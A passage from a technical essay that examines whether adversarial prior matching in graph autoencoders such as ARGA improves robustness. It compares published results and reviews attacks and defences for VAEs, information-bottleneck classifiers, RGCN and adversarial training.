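Anyone who fills the gap has to choose a form for the missing loss. Minimising log(1 - D(z)) works badly early in training, when the discriminator easily recognises embeddings. If D = sigmoid(s), where s is the discriminator's score before the sigmoid, the slope of log(1 - D) with respect to s is -D, so at D = 0.01 the encoder gets almost no signal. Minimising -log D(z) pushes the embeddings in the same direction, but its slope is -(1 - D), which is -0.99 at D = 0.01. Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarially regularized graph attention networks for inductive learning on partially labeled graphs*, use the second form and list it as a separate update in their algorithm.

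### One distribution for all nodes, or one for each

There is an older way to impose a prior on a graph autoencoder. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders*, introduced both the plain graph autoencoder (GAE), which is ARGA without the discriminator, and a variational version (VGAE). VGAE's encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every coordinate of every node's embedding, and training samples the embedding from that Gaussian. The loss includes a Kullback-Leibler (KL) term, which measures how far each node's Gaussian is from the standard Gaussian. For one coordinate it is

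KL = ½ (μ² + σ² - 1 - log σ²)

The KL term is zero only if μ = 0 and σ = 1, so it pulls every node towards the same distribution, while the discriminator constrains only the distribution of all the nodes' embeddings pooled together.

Suppose each node in a graph has a one-dimensional Gaussian embedding with variance 0.25, and the nodes' means follow a Gaussian centred on 0 with variance 0.75. The pooled embeddings then follow the standard Gaussian exactly, because the variances add up to 1, and no discriminator can do better than chance. The KL term is still positive for every node. It is 0.32 for a node with mean 0 and 1.44 for a node with mean 1.5, and the average over the graph is 0.69.

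The general relation for N nodes is

(1/N) Σ_i KL(q_i ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p) + I

where q_i is node i's distribution, q is the average of all of them and I is the mutual information between a node's identity and its embedding. I measures how much an embedding reveals about which node it belongs to. In the example, the first term on the right is zero and the whole 0.69 is I. The KL term thus charges the encoder for making nodes distinguishable, which reconstruction needs. Prior matching charges only for the mismatch between q and p (a discriminator measures that mismatch somewhat differently, but it too vanishes when q equals p).

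If two nodes swapped embeddings, the pool of embeddings would be the same, and so would the discriminator's output. The discriminator therefore doesn't constrain which node gets which embedding, or whether similar nodes are close together. The encoder and the reconstruction loss must determine both.

In practice, the KL term does not reliably make the pooled distribution of embeddings match the prior. The variational autoencoder that Makhzani and colleagues trained on digit images left several empty regions, and *Distribution Matching in Variational Inference* (2018) lists matching the pooled distribution among the main challenges of such models. The KL term has a firmer statistical basis, however, because the variational autoencoder is guaranteed to maximise a lower bound on the likelihood of the data. The adversarial autoencoder loses this guarantee, as *Adversarial Variational Bayes* (2017)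 points out.

A Gaussian prior also fits poorly with the inner-product decoder. Kipf and Welling call it "potentially a poor choice" because the decoder tends to push embeddings away from zero. If ARGA's embeddings matched the standard Gaussian perfectly, the inner products of random pairs would be symmetric around zero with a standard deviation of 4. The decoder would then give half of all pairs an edge probability above 1/2, however the nodes were arranged, whereas only one pair in 675 has an edge in Cora.

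This matters less because Kipf and Welling give the rare edges more weight in the loss, which raises all the predicted probabilities anyway, and because AUC depends only on how the pairs are ranked. VGAE still did better than GAE on Cora and Citeseer, though worse on PubMed.

ARVGA, the variational version of ARGA, uses both constraints. It keeps VGAE's per-node KL term and adds the discriminator.

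### Link prediction and clustering

The table gives link-prediction AUC in percent and clustering accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. The clustering figures for PubMed come from the 2019 paper, since the original covered only Cora and Citeseer.

| Model | AUC, Cora | AUC, Citeseer | AUC, PubMed | Clustering, Cora | Clustering, Citeseer | Clustering, PubMed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
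| GAE | 91.0 | 89.5 | 96.4 | 0.596 | 0.408 | 0.672 |
| VGAE | 91.4 | 90.8 | 94.4 | 0.609 | 0.344 | 0.630 |
| ARGA | 92.4 | 91.9 | 96.8 | 0.640 | 0.573 | 0.668 |
| ARVGA | 92.4 | 92.4 | 96.5 | 0.638 | 0.544 | 0.690 |

The fairest test of the discriminator is to compare ARGA with GAE, and ARVGA with VGAE. In link prediction, ARGA gains 1.4 points over GAE on Cora, 2.4 on Citeseer and 0.4 on PubMed. Pan and colleagues highlight a 2.5% gain in average precision on PubMed, but this is over VGAE, the weaker baseline on that dataset. Compared with GAE, ARGA raises average precision from 96.5 to 97.1.

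Even these gains may not be due to the discriminator. The GAE and VGAE scores in the ARGA paper are identical to Kipf and Welling's, including the standard errors, so they were very probably copied. Kipf and Welling trained for 200 iterations with a learning rate of 0.01 on every dataset. Pan and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001, and on PubMed they trained for 2,000 iterations. They describe these settings as applying to all the autoencoders, but retraining the baselines this way would probably not have produced identical scores. ARGA therefore seems to have trained on PubMed for ten times as many iterations as the model it beat by 0.4 points.

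The standard errors are also puzzling. For AUC on Cora, the paper reports 0.02 for GAE and 0.003 for ARGA, both over ten runs. If these are percentage points, like the scores, ARGA's runs differed by only about 0.01 points, which is hard to believe for a network that starts from random weights. If they are fractions, GAE's standard error is 2 points, which is larger than the 1.4-point gain.

Clustering on Citeseer shows the largest effect, with ARGA's accuracy 16.5 points above GAE's. But GAE is a weak baseline on this dataset. Plain k-means, which the 2019 paper lists as using only the node features, reaches 0.540, 3.3 points below ARGA. GAE's embeddings therefore cluster worse than the raw features, and most of ARGA's gain over GAE only makes up for that loss.

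On PubMed, ARGA is slightly less accurate than GAE, and DeepWalk, an older method that ignores the features, is more accurate than both, at 0.684. ARGA does better than GAE on other measures, such as normalised mutual information, which scores the overlap between clusters and true classes (0.305 against 0.277). ARVGA is six points more accurate than VGAE. The discriminator therefore helps clustering more often than not, but the size of the gain varies enormously with the dataset. Pan and colleagues overstate this when they report a "dramatic improvement on all five metrics" over all baselines. The clustering tables also have no error bars.

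The 2019 paper treats the gap between ARGA and GAE in link prediction as evidence that the embedding is robust. But like the original paper, it tests only unperturbed graphs, so the results don't show whether matching embeddings to a prior helps them resist an attack.

### Changing the prior and the decoder

In 2019, Pan and colleagues tested whether the improvement in the embeddings depended on matching a Gaussian in particular by training six versions of their model with a Gaussian and with a uniform prior. In clustering, the two priors gave very similar results in most cases. In link prediction, ARGA did slightly better with the Gaussian and ARVGA slightly better with the uniform prior.

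The exception was a version whose decoder is two graph convolutional layers instead of an inner product. Its link-prediction scores fell sharply on every dataset under the uniform prior. This version was already weak, with an AUC of 77.9 on Cora even with the better-performing decoder settings of the main table. Changing the decoder therefore lowered ARGA's AUC on Cora by ten times as much as adding the discriminator had raised it.

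Reconstructing the features along with the edges brought the score back to 91.3. In the variational model, it also raised clustering accuracy on Cora from 0.638 to 0.711, a larger gain than the discriminator gave. On PubMed, the same change lowered accuracy from 0.690 to 0.640.

The shape of the prior thus seems to matter little, at least with an inner-product decoder. The gains could come from something more generic, such as a limit on the length of the embeddings or the noise that a constantly changing discriminator adds to training. A control experiment could replace the discriminator with a simple penalty on embedding length and train both models for the same number of iterations. If the penalty did as well, it would achieve the same effect with shorter training epochs.

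Link prediction on Cora also varied with embedding size, improving between 8 and 16 dimensions, fluctuating at 32 and then rising markedly from 64 up to 1,024. All the scores in the table use 16 dimensions, so they don't show whether the discriminator would still help with larger embeddings.

### Related designs

Other researchers applied discriminators to graph embeddings around the same time. According to Xiao and colleagues, the first such method was adversarial network embedding (ANE), which combines prior matching with a variant of DeepWalk. ANE uses only the graph's edges, and Pan and colleagues present ARGA's use of node features as its main advantage over methods of this kind.

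NetRA, another edges-only method, drops the fixed prior. It also replaces the ordinary discriminator with that of a Wasserstein GAN to make training more stable. A Wasserstein discriminator outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability, and the difference in average score between the two sets of vectors estimates how far one distribution would have to move to become the other. This estimate still gives the encoder a useful gradient when the distributions barely overlap, where log(1 - D) fails. *Learning Priors for Adversarial Autoencoders* (2019), which presents a model for images, also drops the fixed prior. Another network transforms a simple distribution into a better-suited one, and training alternates between improving this prior and matching the embeddings to it.

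Xiao and colleagues' own model, AGAIN, classifies nodes that join the graph after training. Its encoder samples up to 25 neighbours of each node and 10 neighbours of each of those, and learns how much weight to give each one. AGAIN has no decoder and passes the embeddings straight to a classifier. The discriminator therefore regularises a model that already learns from class labels, so there is little risk that the encoder will merely copy its input.

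AGAIN probably can't match its prior. As its equations are written, the encoder's last steps replace negative numbers with zero and scale each embedding to length 1. The prior is a 256-dimensional Gaussian centred on zero, for which Xiao and colleagues tried variances of 10^-4, 10^-2, 1, 10^2 and 10^4. Samples from these have typical lengths of 0.16, 1.6, 16, 160 and 1,600, and about half of their coordinates are negative. A discriminator could distinguish them from the embeddings by sign alone, and the adversarial loss can't make this encoder's output match the prior.

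The discriminator's effect on accuracy is accordingly modest. Xiao and colleagues also trained the model without it, so this comparison is cleaner than the one between ARGA and GAE. With 20 labels per class, adding the discriminator changed accuracy on new nodes from 80.0% to 79.9% on Cora, from 69.2% to 70.0% on Citeseer, from 77.1% to 77.5% on PubMed and from 79.3% to 80.1% on BlogCatalog, a social network of bloggers. The standard deviations over ten runs range from 0.4 to 1.9 points. Across three label counts and four datasets, the discriminator raised accuracy in nine of twelve cases.

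On Cora, the discriminator also made the classes look better separated in a two-dimensional projection of the embeddings. The silhouette score, which compares distances within and between clusters, rose from 0.280 to 0.325, but accuracy did not rise. Such projections, which Pan and colleagues also offer as evidence, are therefore a poor guide to how well a model classifies.

Graph autoencoders remain an active subject. *Generalized Graph Transformer Variational Autoencoder* (2025) builds on VGAE and identifies a weakness in GCN and attention encoders, which pass information only between neighbours. This weakness is separate from how the embeddings are distributed. One such paper is not enough to tell whether researchers have abandoned the discriminator for graphs or still favour it. Researchers who study attacks have given prior matching little attention. None of the seven defences that Mujkanovic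 and colleagues attacked trains a discriminator on the embeddings.

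## Whether a fixed prior makes embeddings robust

Pan and colleagues justify the prior by its benefits on sparse, noisy data. To show that it also protects against an attacker would take a longer argument, with three premises:

1. Prior matching confines embeddings to a known region of the embedding space.
2. When embeddings are confined, a small change to an input moves its embedding only a little.
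3. When an embedding moves only a little, the prediction made from it stays the same.

Confinement is the most secure of these, but it is weaker than it sounds. The only embeddings the discriminator receives are those of the training graph, so training does not ensure that embeddings stay inside the region when an evasion attack later alters the graph. The region is also large enough for an embedding to move from one class to another without leaving it. In the 16 dimensions that ARGA uses, 95% of samples from a standard Gaussian have a length between 2.6 and 5.4, and two random samples are typically 5.7 apart.

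In a poisoning attack, the discriminator pushes the altered graph's embeddings towards the prior just as it would a clean graph's, while the reconstruction loss trains the encoder to reproduce the attacker's edges.

### A perfect match with a fragile encoder

The claim that confined embeddings move little is false, and a one-dimensional example is enough to refute it. Let the input U be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the encoder be

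z_k = Φ^(-1)(fractional part of kU)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and k is a positive integer. As U goes from 0 to 1, kU passes through k whole units at constant speed, so its fractional part is again uniform. Φ^(-1) turns a uniform number into a standard normal one. Every z_k therefore matches the prior exactly, and no discriminator can do better than chance on any of them.

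If U moves from 0.51 to 0.53, the embedding with k = 1 goes from 0.03 to 0.08, a shift of 0.05. With k = 20, the fractional part goes from 0.2 to 0.6 and the embedding from -0.84 to 0.25, a shift of about 1.10. The shift is much larger around U = 0.5, where z_20 drops from 2.88 to -2.88 as U goes from 0.4999 to 0.5001.

A fixed prior allows nearby embeddings to be pulled far apart even if the encoder has no jumps, as one might expect of a neural network, and a decoder can still work. z_20 meets neither condition, since it jumps and twenty different inputs share each embedding, but a two-dimensional example meets both. Suppose a smooth encoder's embeddings follow a two-dimensional standard Gaussian. Rotating each embedding about the origin by 60r radians, where r is its distance from the origin, leaves the distribution unchanged because the Gaussian looks the same from every direction. The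 rotation introduces no jumps, and a decoder can undo it because r has not changed. But two embeddings that lay in the same direction at distances 1 and 1.05 are now 172 degrees apart, and the gap between them has grown from 0.05 to 2.04.

A trained encoder probably won't look like this, because a two-layer GCN has limited capacity to represent such an irregular function and ordinary training tends to find smoother ones. That smoothness comes from the architecture and the optimiser. The discriminator's loss is the same for the smooth encoder and the fragile one, so it doesn't favour either.

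Swapping two nodes' embeddings does not change the discriminator's loss, so the loss does not reflect whether a node has moved into another class's region. Running the discriminator after training to detect such moves would not help either, because the other class's region is part of the prior and the discriminator would classify an embedding there as normal.

### A Gaussian has no gap between classes

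Even a small movement changes the prediction if the embedding started close to a decision boundary. The number of embeddings close to a boundary depends on the prior, and a Gaussian is a poor choice in this respect.

Suppose two classes are equally common and the classifier separates them with a flat boundary through the centre of the standard Gaussian prior. Along any single direction, the prior is a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, so 8% of the embeddings lie within 0.1 of the boundary and 38% within 0.5. A curved boundary can't lower these percentages, because by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, any boundary that splits the distribution in half has at least as much of it within the same distances.

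The toy model from the first section shows what this means for an added edge. Let m be a node's distance from the boundary, positive on the node's own side, and let the last layer take a plain average over the k nodes in the node's neighbourhood, including the node itself. Assume that the vectors going into this average also follow the Gaussian. Among Cora's 2,708 nodes, the one furthest on the wrong side would then be at about -3.5. Linking the target to it gives a new average of (km - 3.5)/(k + 1), which puts the target on the wrong side if m is below 3.5/k. For a node with four neighbours, k = 5 and the threshold is 0.7. About 52% of nodes are that close to the boundary. For a node with 29 neighbours, the share is 9%.

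The embeddings could instead form two tight clusters, at +1 and -1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The overall variance is nearly the same, but the most extreme node is at about -1.3, so the threshold for k = 5 is 0.27, and no node is that close to the boundary. One added edge therefore flips none of the four-neighbour nodes, compared with half in the Gaussian case. Yet a discriminator would easily distinguish the clusters from a Gaussian, and the encoder would have to fill the gap between them to prevent this.

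The model is crude, since real discriminators don't enforce an exact match and real classifiers use many directions at once. But it shows that prior matching can fail to increase robustness and can even reduce it. A prior with a separate peak for each class would avoid this problem, though the encoder could still be as fragile as z_20 with that prior.

### Noise and a limit on information

The best counterargument in favour of priors relies on the noise and KL term of a variational encoder rather than on a discriminator. The KL term limits how much information an embedding can carry about its input, so an attacker who can change only that information has less to manipulate.

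A clean input and its altered version are guaranteed to have overlapping embedding distributions if each distribution's KL divergence from the prior is below log 2, or about 0.69. This is because two distributions that don't overlap occupy separate regions, at least one of which holds no more than half of the prior's probability, and a distribution confined to such a region has a KL divergence of at least log 2 from the prior. If both divergences are at most some smaller value C, Pinsker's inequality implies that the probability of any given prediction can differ by at most √(2C) between the two inputs. With C = 0.02, that is 20 percentage points.

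Log 2 is also the amount of information an embedding needs to separate two equally common classes without error. The guarantee therefore ends where the embedding can carry one reliable yes-or-no label, and seven equally common classes would need 1.95. Gaussian embeddings come close to this limit. Two of them with means of 0.87 and -0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.5 each have a KL term of 0.69, and a classifier that uses only the sign of a sample tells them apart 96% of the time. Whether a small change to the input can turn one into the other still depends on the encoder. Training also limits the KL term only on average over the training inputs, so an altered input may have a much larger one.

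Noise might still help indirectly. Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, describe how an almost noiseless autoencoder can act like a lookup table, in which neighbouring embeddings decode to unrelated images. An attacker can then get a completely different output by changing the embedding slightly. Noise makes neighbouring embeddings hard to tell apart, so the model reconstructs better if it assigns them to similar inputs.

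They also argue that a lookup table leaves gaps in the pooled distribution, which attackers can exploit. Prior matching closes such gaps, but z_20 fills its prior without any gaps and is still close to a lookup table.

Randomised smoothing adds noise to the input, so one can calculate how much the noise masks an attacker's change. A variational encoder adds noise to the embedding, after the encoder may already have magnified the attacker's change. None of this applies to ARGA, because its encoder is deterministic. ARVGA does add noise, but its noise and KL term come from VGAE, not from the discriminator.

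### Attacks on variational autoencoders

Experiments on images test this reply more directly, because a standard variational autoencoder (VAE) has both the noise and the fixed Gaussian prior. Willetts and colleagues attacked such models by looking for a distortion d that minimises

KL(q(z|x + d) ‖ q(z|x_t)) + λ‖d‖

where x is the original image, x_t is a target image and λ sets the price of a visible change. For a VAE trained on celebrity photographs, they found a distortion that made a picture of the actor Hugh Jackman come out looking substantially like the editor Anna Wintour.

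They also trained classifiers on the embeddings and attacked the encoder using a target from another class. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy in percent on two ten-class image datasets, SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), before and after the attack.

| Model | SVHN, clean | SVHN, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard VAE | 72 | 15 | 57 | 16 |
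| β-TCVAE | 69 | 46 | 49 | 26 |
| Seatbelt-VAE | 78 | 57 | 48 | 39 |

The standard VAE ends up not far above the 10% that random guessing would give. Its prior did not protect it.

The β-TCVAE is more interesting for prior matching. It adds weight to a penalty called total correlation, which measures how strongly the coordinates of the embedding depend on each other in the pooled distribution q. When the coordinates of the prior p are independent, as in a standard Gaussian, the mismatch that prior matching tries to remove splits into

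KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ Π_j q_j) + Σ_j KL(q_j ‖ p_j)

where q_j and p_j are the distributions of coordinate j. The first term on the right is the total correlation. So the β-TCVAE puts extra pressure on part of the same mismatch that a discriminator detects, and it kept 46% accuracy on SVHN where the standard VAE kept 15%. Of all the results in this section, this one favours prior matching the most.

Willetts and colleagues, however, attribute the gain to the extra noise. With the larger penalty, the encoder mapped each image to a wider Gaussian, and the Gaussians of different images overlapped more. A deterministic encoder such as ARGA's does not produce Gaussians, so it cannot gain noise this way. Their Seatbelt-VAE applies the same penalty to a model with several layers of embeddings, all of which feed the decoder, so part of its further gain comes from the architecture.

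The attack leaves some doubt about the results because it penalises distortion rather than capping it, so the models may have faced changes of different sizes. Willetts and colleagues also report that on the Seatbelt-VAE the optimiser stayed close to the original image, which they take as a sign of robustness, but the same thing would happen if the optimiser lacked useful gradients. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) repeats the conclusion that such penalties can make models more robust whether or not they separate the factors behind the data, but for the β-TCVAE it relies on the same experiments.

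Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, searched for the input distortion within a fixed size limit that moves the embedding furthest. In a VAE with two-dimensional embeddings, almost indistinguishable versions of one image were embedded in very different parts of the space. They also found that earlier defences for VAEs did not transfer well between datasets.

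Their own defence corrects the attacked embedding without changing training. Starting from that embedding, it takes random steps guided by gradients towards embeddings that are probable under p(x_a|z) p(z), where x_a is the attacked image. The prior p(z) contributes, but it does not identify the right region, since the wrong region may be just as probable under it. The decoder's term p(x_a|z) separates the two. The attacked image still looks like the original, so this term is high for embeddings that decode to something like the original.

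Kuzina and colleagues report a consistent gain in robustness against attackers who have no access to the correction step. An adaptive attacker would include that step when searching for a perturbation. Their theoretical bound also holds only for vanishingly small changes to continuous inputs, whereas graph edges can only be added or removed whole.

Researchers have disagreed about whether a heavier KL term improves robustness. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) recounts the dispute over the β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term by β. One group found models with larger β more robust, and another challenged this using different measures. A third blamed the objective, which, as in the z_k example, does not control what the encoder does away from the training data, and concluded that the encoder needs a separate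 smoothness constraint.

### Information-bottleneck classifiers

The variational information bottleneck (VIB), which Alemi and colleagues introduced in 2017, drops the decoder and applies the KL term to a classifier. Its loss for an input x with class y is

E[-log q(y|z)] + β KL(p(z|x) ‖ N(0, I))

where the expectation is over noisy embeddings z from the encoder p(z|x), and q(y|z) is the classifier. The aim is an embedding that keeps what is needed to predict the class and discards the rest. If attackers mostly exploit irrelevant detail, discarding it should help, and several studies reported that it did. A related model, the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB), replaces the single Gaussian with one per class, each with its own centre. Its designers reported better robustness than adversarial training, at no cost in ordinary accuracy.

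Korshunova and colleagues, including Alemi, retested these claims. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they first used a single-step attack that shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. VIB did much better than an undefended network. But it also beat the 10% accuracy expected from guessing when the attack could shift each pixel by 0.5. With pixel values between 0 and 1, shifts of that size can turn any image solid grey, so no classifier should do better than guessing. VIB's gradients must therefore have pointed the attack in the wrong direction.

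They then ran PGD with 40 steps and a limit of 0.2 per pixel, restarting it from different random points. As the number of restarts grew, VIB's accuracy fell to zero.

On CIFAR-10, some undefended networks scored higher under one run of a standard PGD attack than the 45.8% reported for an adversarially trained network. Under a combination of stronger attacks, the undefended networks' accuracy dropped to zero. Results for CEB models varied widely with the random seed, and the best model kept 15.8% accuracy, compared with over 90% on clean images. Korshunova and colleagues consider it an open question whether bottlenecks improve on an undefended network at all. They conclude that earlier studies overestimated the benefit because weak gradient attacks fail on the models' uneven loss surfaces.

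Korshunova and colleagues examined the underlying idea in a small experiment. Each input has two features. The sign of the first always gives the class, and its size ranges up to 10, so an attacker usually needs a large change to flip it. The sign of the second gives the class 90% of the time, and its size never exceeds 1. An ideal bottleneck would pass on only the sign of the first feature. The trained VIB classifier used both features, and an attacker could fool it by shifting the second by 1. The researchers don't know why, but list the training method and the approximations in the loss among the possible causes.

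Even an ideal bottleneck would offer no general protection, because mutual information doesn't depend on a feature's scale, while an attacker's budget limits the size of the change. If the first feature were divided by 1,000, its sign would still give the class every time, so it would carry as much information as before and the ideal bottleneck would still choose it. But a change of 0.01 would now always be enough to flip its sign.

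Wu and colleagues applied the principle to graphs in *Graph Information Bottleneck* (2020). Mujkanovic and colleagues included this model among the 49 they classified, but they attacked none of the models in its category, most of which were not designed as defences. The results on images are a good reason to distrust any robustness figure for such a model if it is based only on transferred attacks.

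### RGCN under adaptive attack

RGCN, one of the seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues did attack, contains a fixed Gaussian prior. Zhu and colleagues proposed it in 2019. It gives each node a Gaussian hidden vector with a mean and a variance for every coordinate. Suspicious information is meant to show up as high variance, which the network can then suppress. In the published code, which differs slightly from the paper's description, a layer works as follows.

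1. Two weight matrices, each followed by a nonlinearity, transform the means and the variances separately. In the first layer, both start out as the node's features.
2. Each mean is multiplied by e^(-γv), where v is its variance and γ is a constant. With γ = 1, a variance of 0.1 leaves 90% of the mean and a variance of 2 leaves 14%.
3. The layer combines the results over each node's neighbours, as in a GCN.

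After the last layer, the network draws a sample from each node's Gaussian and predicts the class from it. The training loss includes

β Σ_i KL(N(m_i, v_i) ‖ N(0, I))

where m_i and v_i are the mean and variance of node i after step 1 of the first layer.

The KL term applies before the network combines any neighbours, so m_i and v_i depend only on the node's own features. For a trained model, the term therefore has the same value on the clean graph and on any graph with altered edges. It might influence robustness to edge changes through the weights it helps to shape, but it doesn't limit how much an added edge can change a node's final vector. It also pulls all the variances towards 1, and if they were all 1, step 2 would suppress no coordinate more than another.

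Mujkanovic and colleagues found that a direct gradient attack was sufficient for RGCN, though they had to raise one constant for numerical stability when attacking through the training process. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reports accuracy on Cora-ML under adaptive evasion attacks, using PGD on the model itself and averaging over five splits. The table shows accuracy in percent. The attack budget is relative to the target's degree for attacks on single nodes, and to the number of edges in the graph for attacks on the whole test set.

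| Attack | Budget | GCN | RGCN | Soft-Median | Network without edges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single nodes | 0% | 82.7 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 72.6 |
| Single nodes | 20% | 40.7 | 46.0 | 72.7 | 72.6 |
| Single nodes | 50% | 12.0 | 18.0 | 62.7 | 72.6 |
| Single nodes | 100% | 2.7 | 6.0 | 46.7 | 72.6 |
| Single nodes | 150% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 72.6 |
| Whole test set | 0% | 85.0 | 85.7 | 85.0 | 65.0 |
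| Whole test set | 5% | 75.3 | 75.0 | 78.6 | 65.0 |
| Whole test set | 10% | 69.6 | 69.1 | 75.5 | 65.0 |
| Whole test set | 20% | 60.9 | 59.8 | 69.5 | 65.0 |
| Whole test set | 40% | 48.4 | 46.1 | 58.1 | 65.0 |

RGCN is slightly more accurate than the GCN on the clean graph. When the attacker targets single nodes, RGCN stays three to six points ahead up to a budget of 100%, but this may be due to chance, since the reported spread at the 20% budget is about ten points for each model. When the attacker targets the whole test set, RGCN is never ahead, and at the largest budget it trails by 2.3 points, with a spread of less than one. Once the attacker can change half as many edges as a target has, RGCN classifies 18% of the targets correctly, compared with 72.6% for a network that ignores the graph.

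Soft-Median is much more robust. Hou and colleagues attribute this to its softened median, which limits how far a few outlying neighbours can shift the result. The median acts on the step that an attacker exploits by adding an edge, and it needs no prior.

RGCN also shares weaknesses with other models. In Mujkanovic and colleagues' poisoning tests, graphs altered to defeat RGCN did a lot of damage to other models too. Together with graphs altered to defeat ProGNN, they were close to the strongest pair of sources for transferred attacks in every case.

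However, these figures are poor evidence about prior matching itself. RGCN applies its KL term to each node separately, in the first layer. It also combines the prior with variance weighting and random sampling, which could have cancelled out any benefit from the prior.

### A direct test for ARGA

Testing ARGA itself would be fairly easy. Its discriminator and decoder are not used once the embeddings exist, so a node classifier built on ARGA is a two-layer GCN encoder with a classifier on top. Because it has no randomness and no filter that blocks gradients, PGD can attack it without the adaptations that SVD-GCN or GNNGuard required.

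The baseline has to be GAE, with the same number of training iterations, learning rate and downstream classifier, so that the discriminator is the only difference. An evasion test would attack each model separately at several budgets, with a cap on the changes to each node. A poisoning test would retrain both models on altered graphs. A third test would add and delete edges at random, though a gain in this test alone would support a much weaker claim.

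Accuracy alone would not show why ARGA did better or worse, so it would also help to record how far each embedding moves under attack, divided by its distance from the decision boundary before the attack. If the discriminator makes the encoder smoother, the embeddings should move less. If it closes the gaps between classes, as in the two-cluster example, the embeddings should start closer to the boundary, and ARGA could turn out less robust than the plain autoencoder.

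## Training on perturbed features and hidden vectors

Adversarial training includes perturbed inputs in its objective, unlike prior matching. It began with image classifiers, where a perturbation can be any small shift in the pixel values. The closest equivalent on a graph is a small shift in the node features, or in the hidden vectors that a GNN computes from them.

### The min-max objective

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reduced the computation needed for this kind of training. Its fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels once, then shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Training minimises the average of the losses on the clean and shifted images. On MNIST digits shifted by ε = 0.25, an ordinary network had an error rate of 89.4%, and a network trained this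 way had 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise.

The general form of the objective comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(‖δ‖ ≤ ε) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, L is the loss on an input x with true class y, and δ is the perturbation. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed inputs it produces. In practice, the two steps alternate.

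1. With the weights fixed, search for a δ within the limit that raises the loss.
2. With δ fixed, compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ with respect to the weights, and update them.
3. Search for a new δ, because the old one was computed for weights that have since changed.

For the first step, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, the many-step search described earlier. They restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of five images per dataset, and each image's final losses were similar. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Their trained networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks they tried. These networks needed to be considerably larger than networks that only classify clean images.

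If the inner maximum is small for an input, no permitted perturbation can raise the loss much. But the search finds only a lower bound on that maximum, so adversarial training doesn't produce a certificate of robustness.

### A penalty on the gradient

For a small perturbation, the loss is approximately linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ, where g is the gradient of L with respect to x

The attacker's best choice is the δ of length ε that lines up best with g. The dual norm of g, written ‖g‖_*, is by definition the largest value of g·u over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1. Scaling u by ε gives

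max_(‖δ‖ ≤ ε) L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖g‖_*

To first order, adversarial training therefore minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty on its slope at the training points. The penalty acts as a regulariser because it favours models whose loss changes slowly around the data.

The form of the penalty depends on how the limit measures size. Take g = (0.3, -0.4) and ε = 0.1.

| Limit on | Best δ | Dual norm of g | Rise in loss |
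| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The largest change to any feature | (0.1, -0.1) | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | 0.07 |
| The Euclidean length of δ | (0.06, -0.08) | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 | 0.05 |
| The sum of all changes | (0, -0.1) | the larger of 0.3 and 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.04 |

FGSM uses the first kind of limit, under which small effects add up across features. A paper in Cora has 1,433 features. If the loss gradient has size 0.01 for each feature, shifting every feature by 0.1 in the direction that increases the loss raises it by about 1.43. If the signs of the shifts are random, their effects mostly cancel, and the loss typically rises or falls by about 0.04. This is why training on random noise gave little protection against attacks in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment.

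The penalty differs from simply keeping the weights small. In logistic regression with weights w, an example has a margin m, which is positive if the prediction is correct, and a loss of log(1 + e^(-m)). FGSM finds the exact worst case here, because shifting each feature by ε lowers the margin by at most ε‖w‖_1, where ‖w‖_1 is the sum of the absolute weights. The worst-case loss is

log(1 + e^(ε‖w‖_1 - m))

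Goodfellow and colleagues' printed formula has the wrong sign on the ε‖w‖_1 term for one of the two classes. Suppose ε‖w‖_1 = 1. The loss rises from 0.693 to 1.313 for an example on the boundary (m = 0), but only from 0.007 to 0.018 for a confident example with m = 5. Ordinary weight decay would add the same amount for both examples. Goodfellow and colleagues found that even a weight-decay coefficient a hundred times smaller than their ε stopped a network from fitting its training data.

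### Where the linear approximation fails

Even in this simple model, the linear formula underestimates the rise in loss. At m = 0 it gives 0.5, but the true rise is 0.62 because the loss curves upward. In general, if the second derivative of the loss is at most M in any direction, the formula can be wrong by up to ½Mε² for perturbations of Euclidean length at most ε. Halving ε halves the penalty but divides this maximum error by four, so the approximation is reliable only for small perturbations.

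A ReLU network also divides the input space into many regions. Its outputs are linear within each region and have kinks at the boundaries, so the gradient at x describes only the region that contains x. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that images and their FGSM versions lie in different regions, and that moving in the FGSM direction crosses more kinks than moving in a random one. Mądry and colleagues found that damaging perturbations became less aligned with the gradient as the permitted radius grew, and that some even pointed against it.

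A model can also minimise the penalty without becoming robust. If the loss around a training point is 1 - cos(20δ), the slope and the penalty are both zero at δ = 0, but the loss has risen by about 1.4 at δ = 0.1. An attack that takes several steps from a random starting point would find this rise, but a single step from δ = 0 would not.

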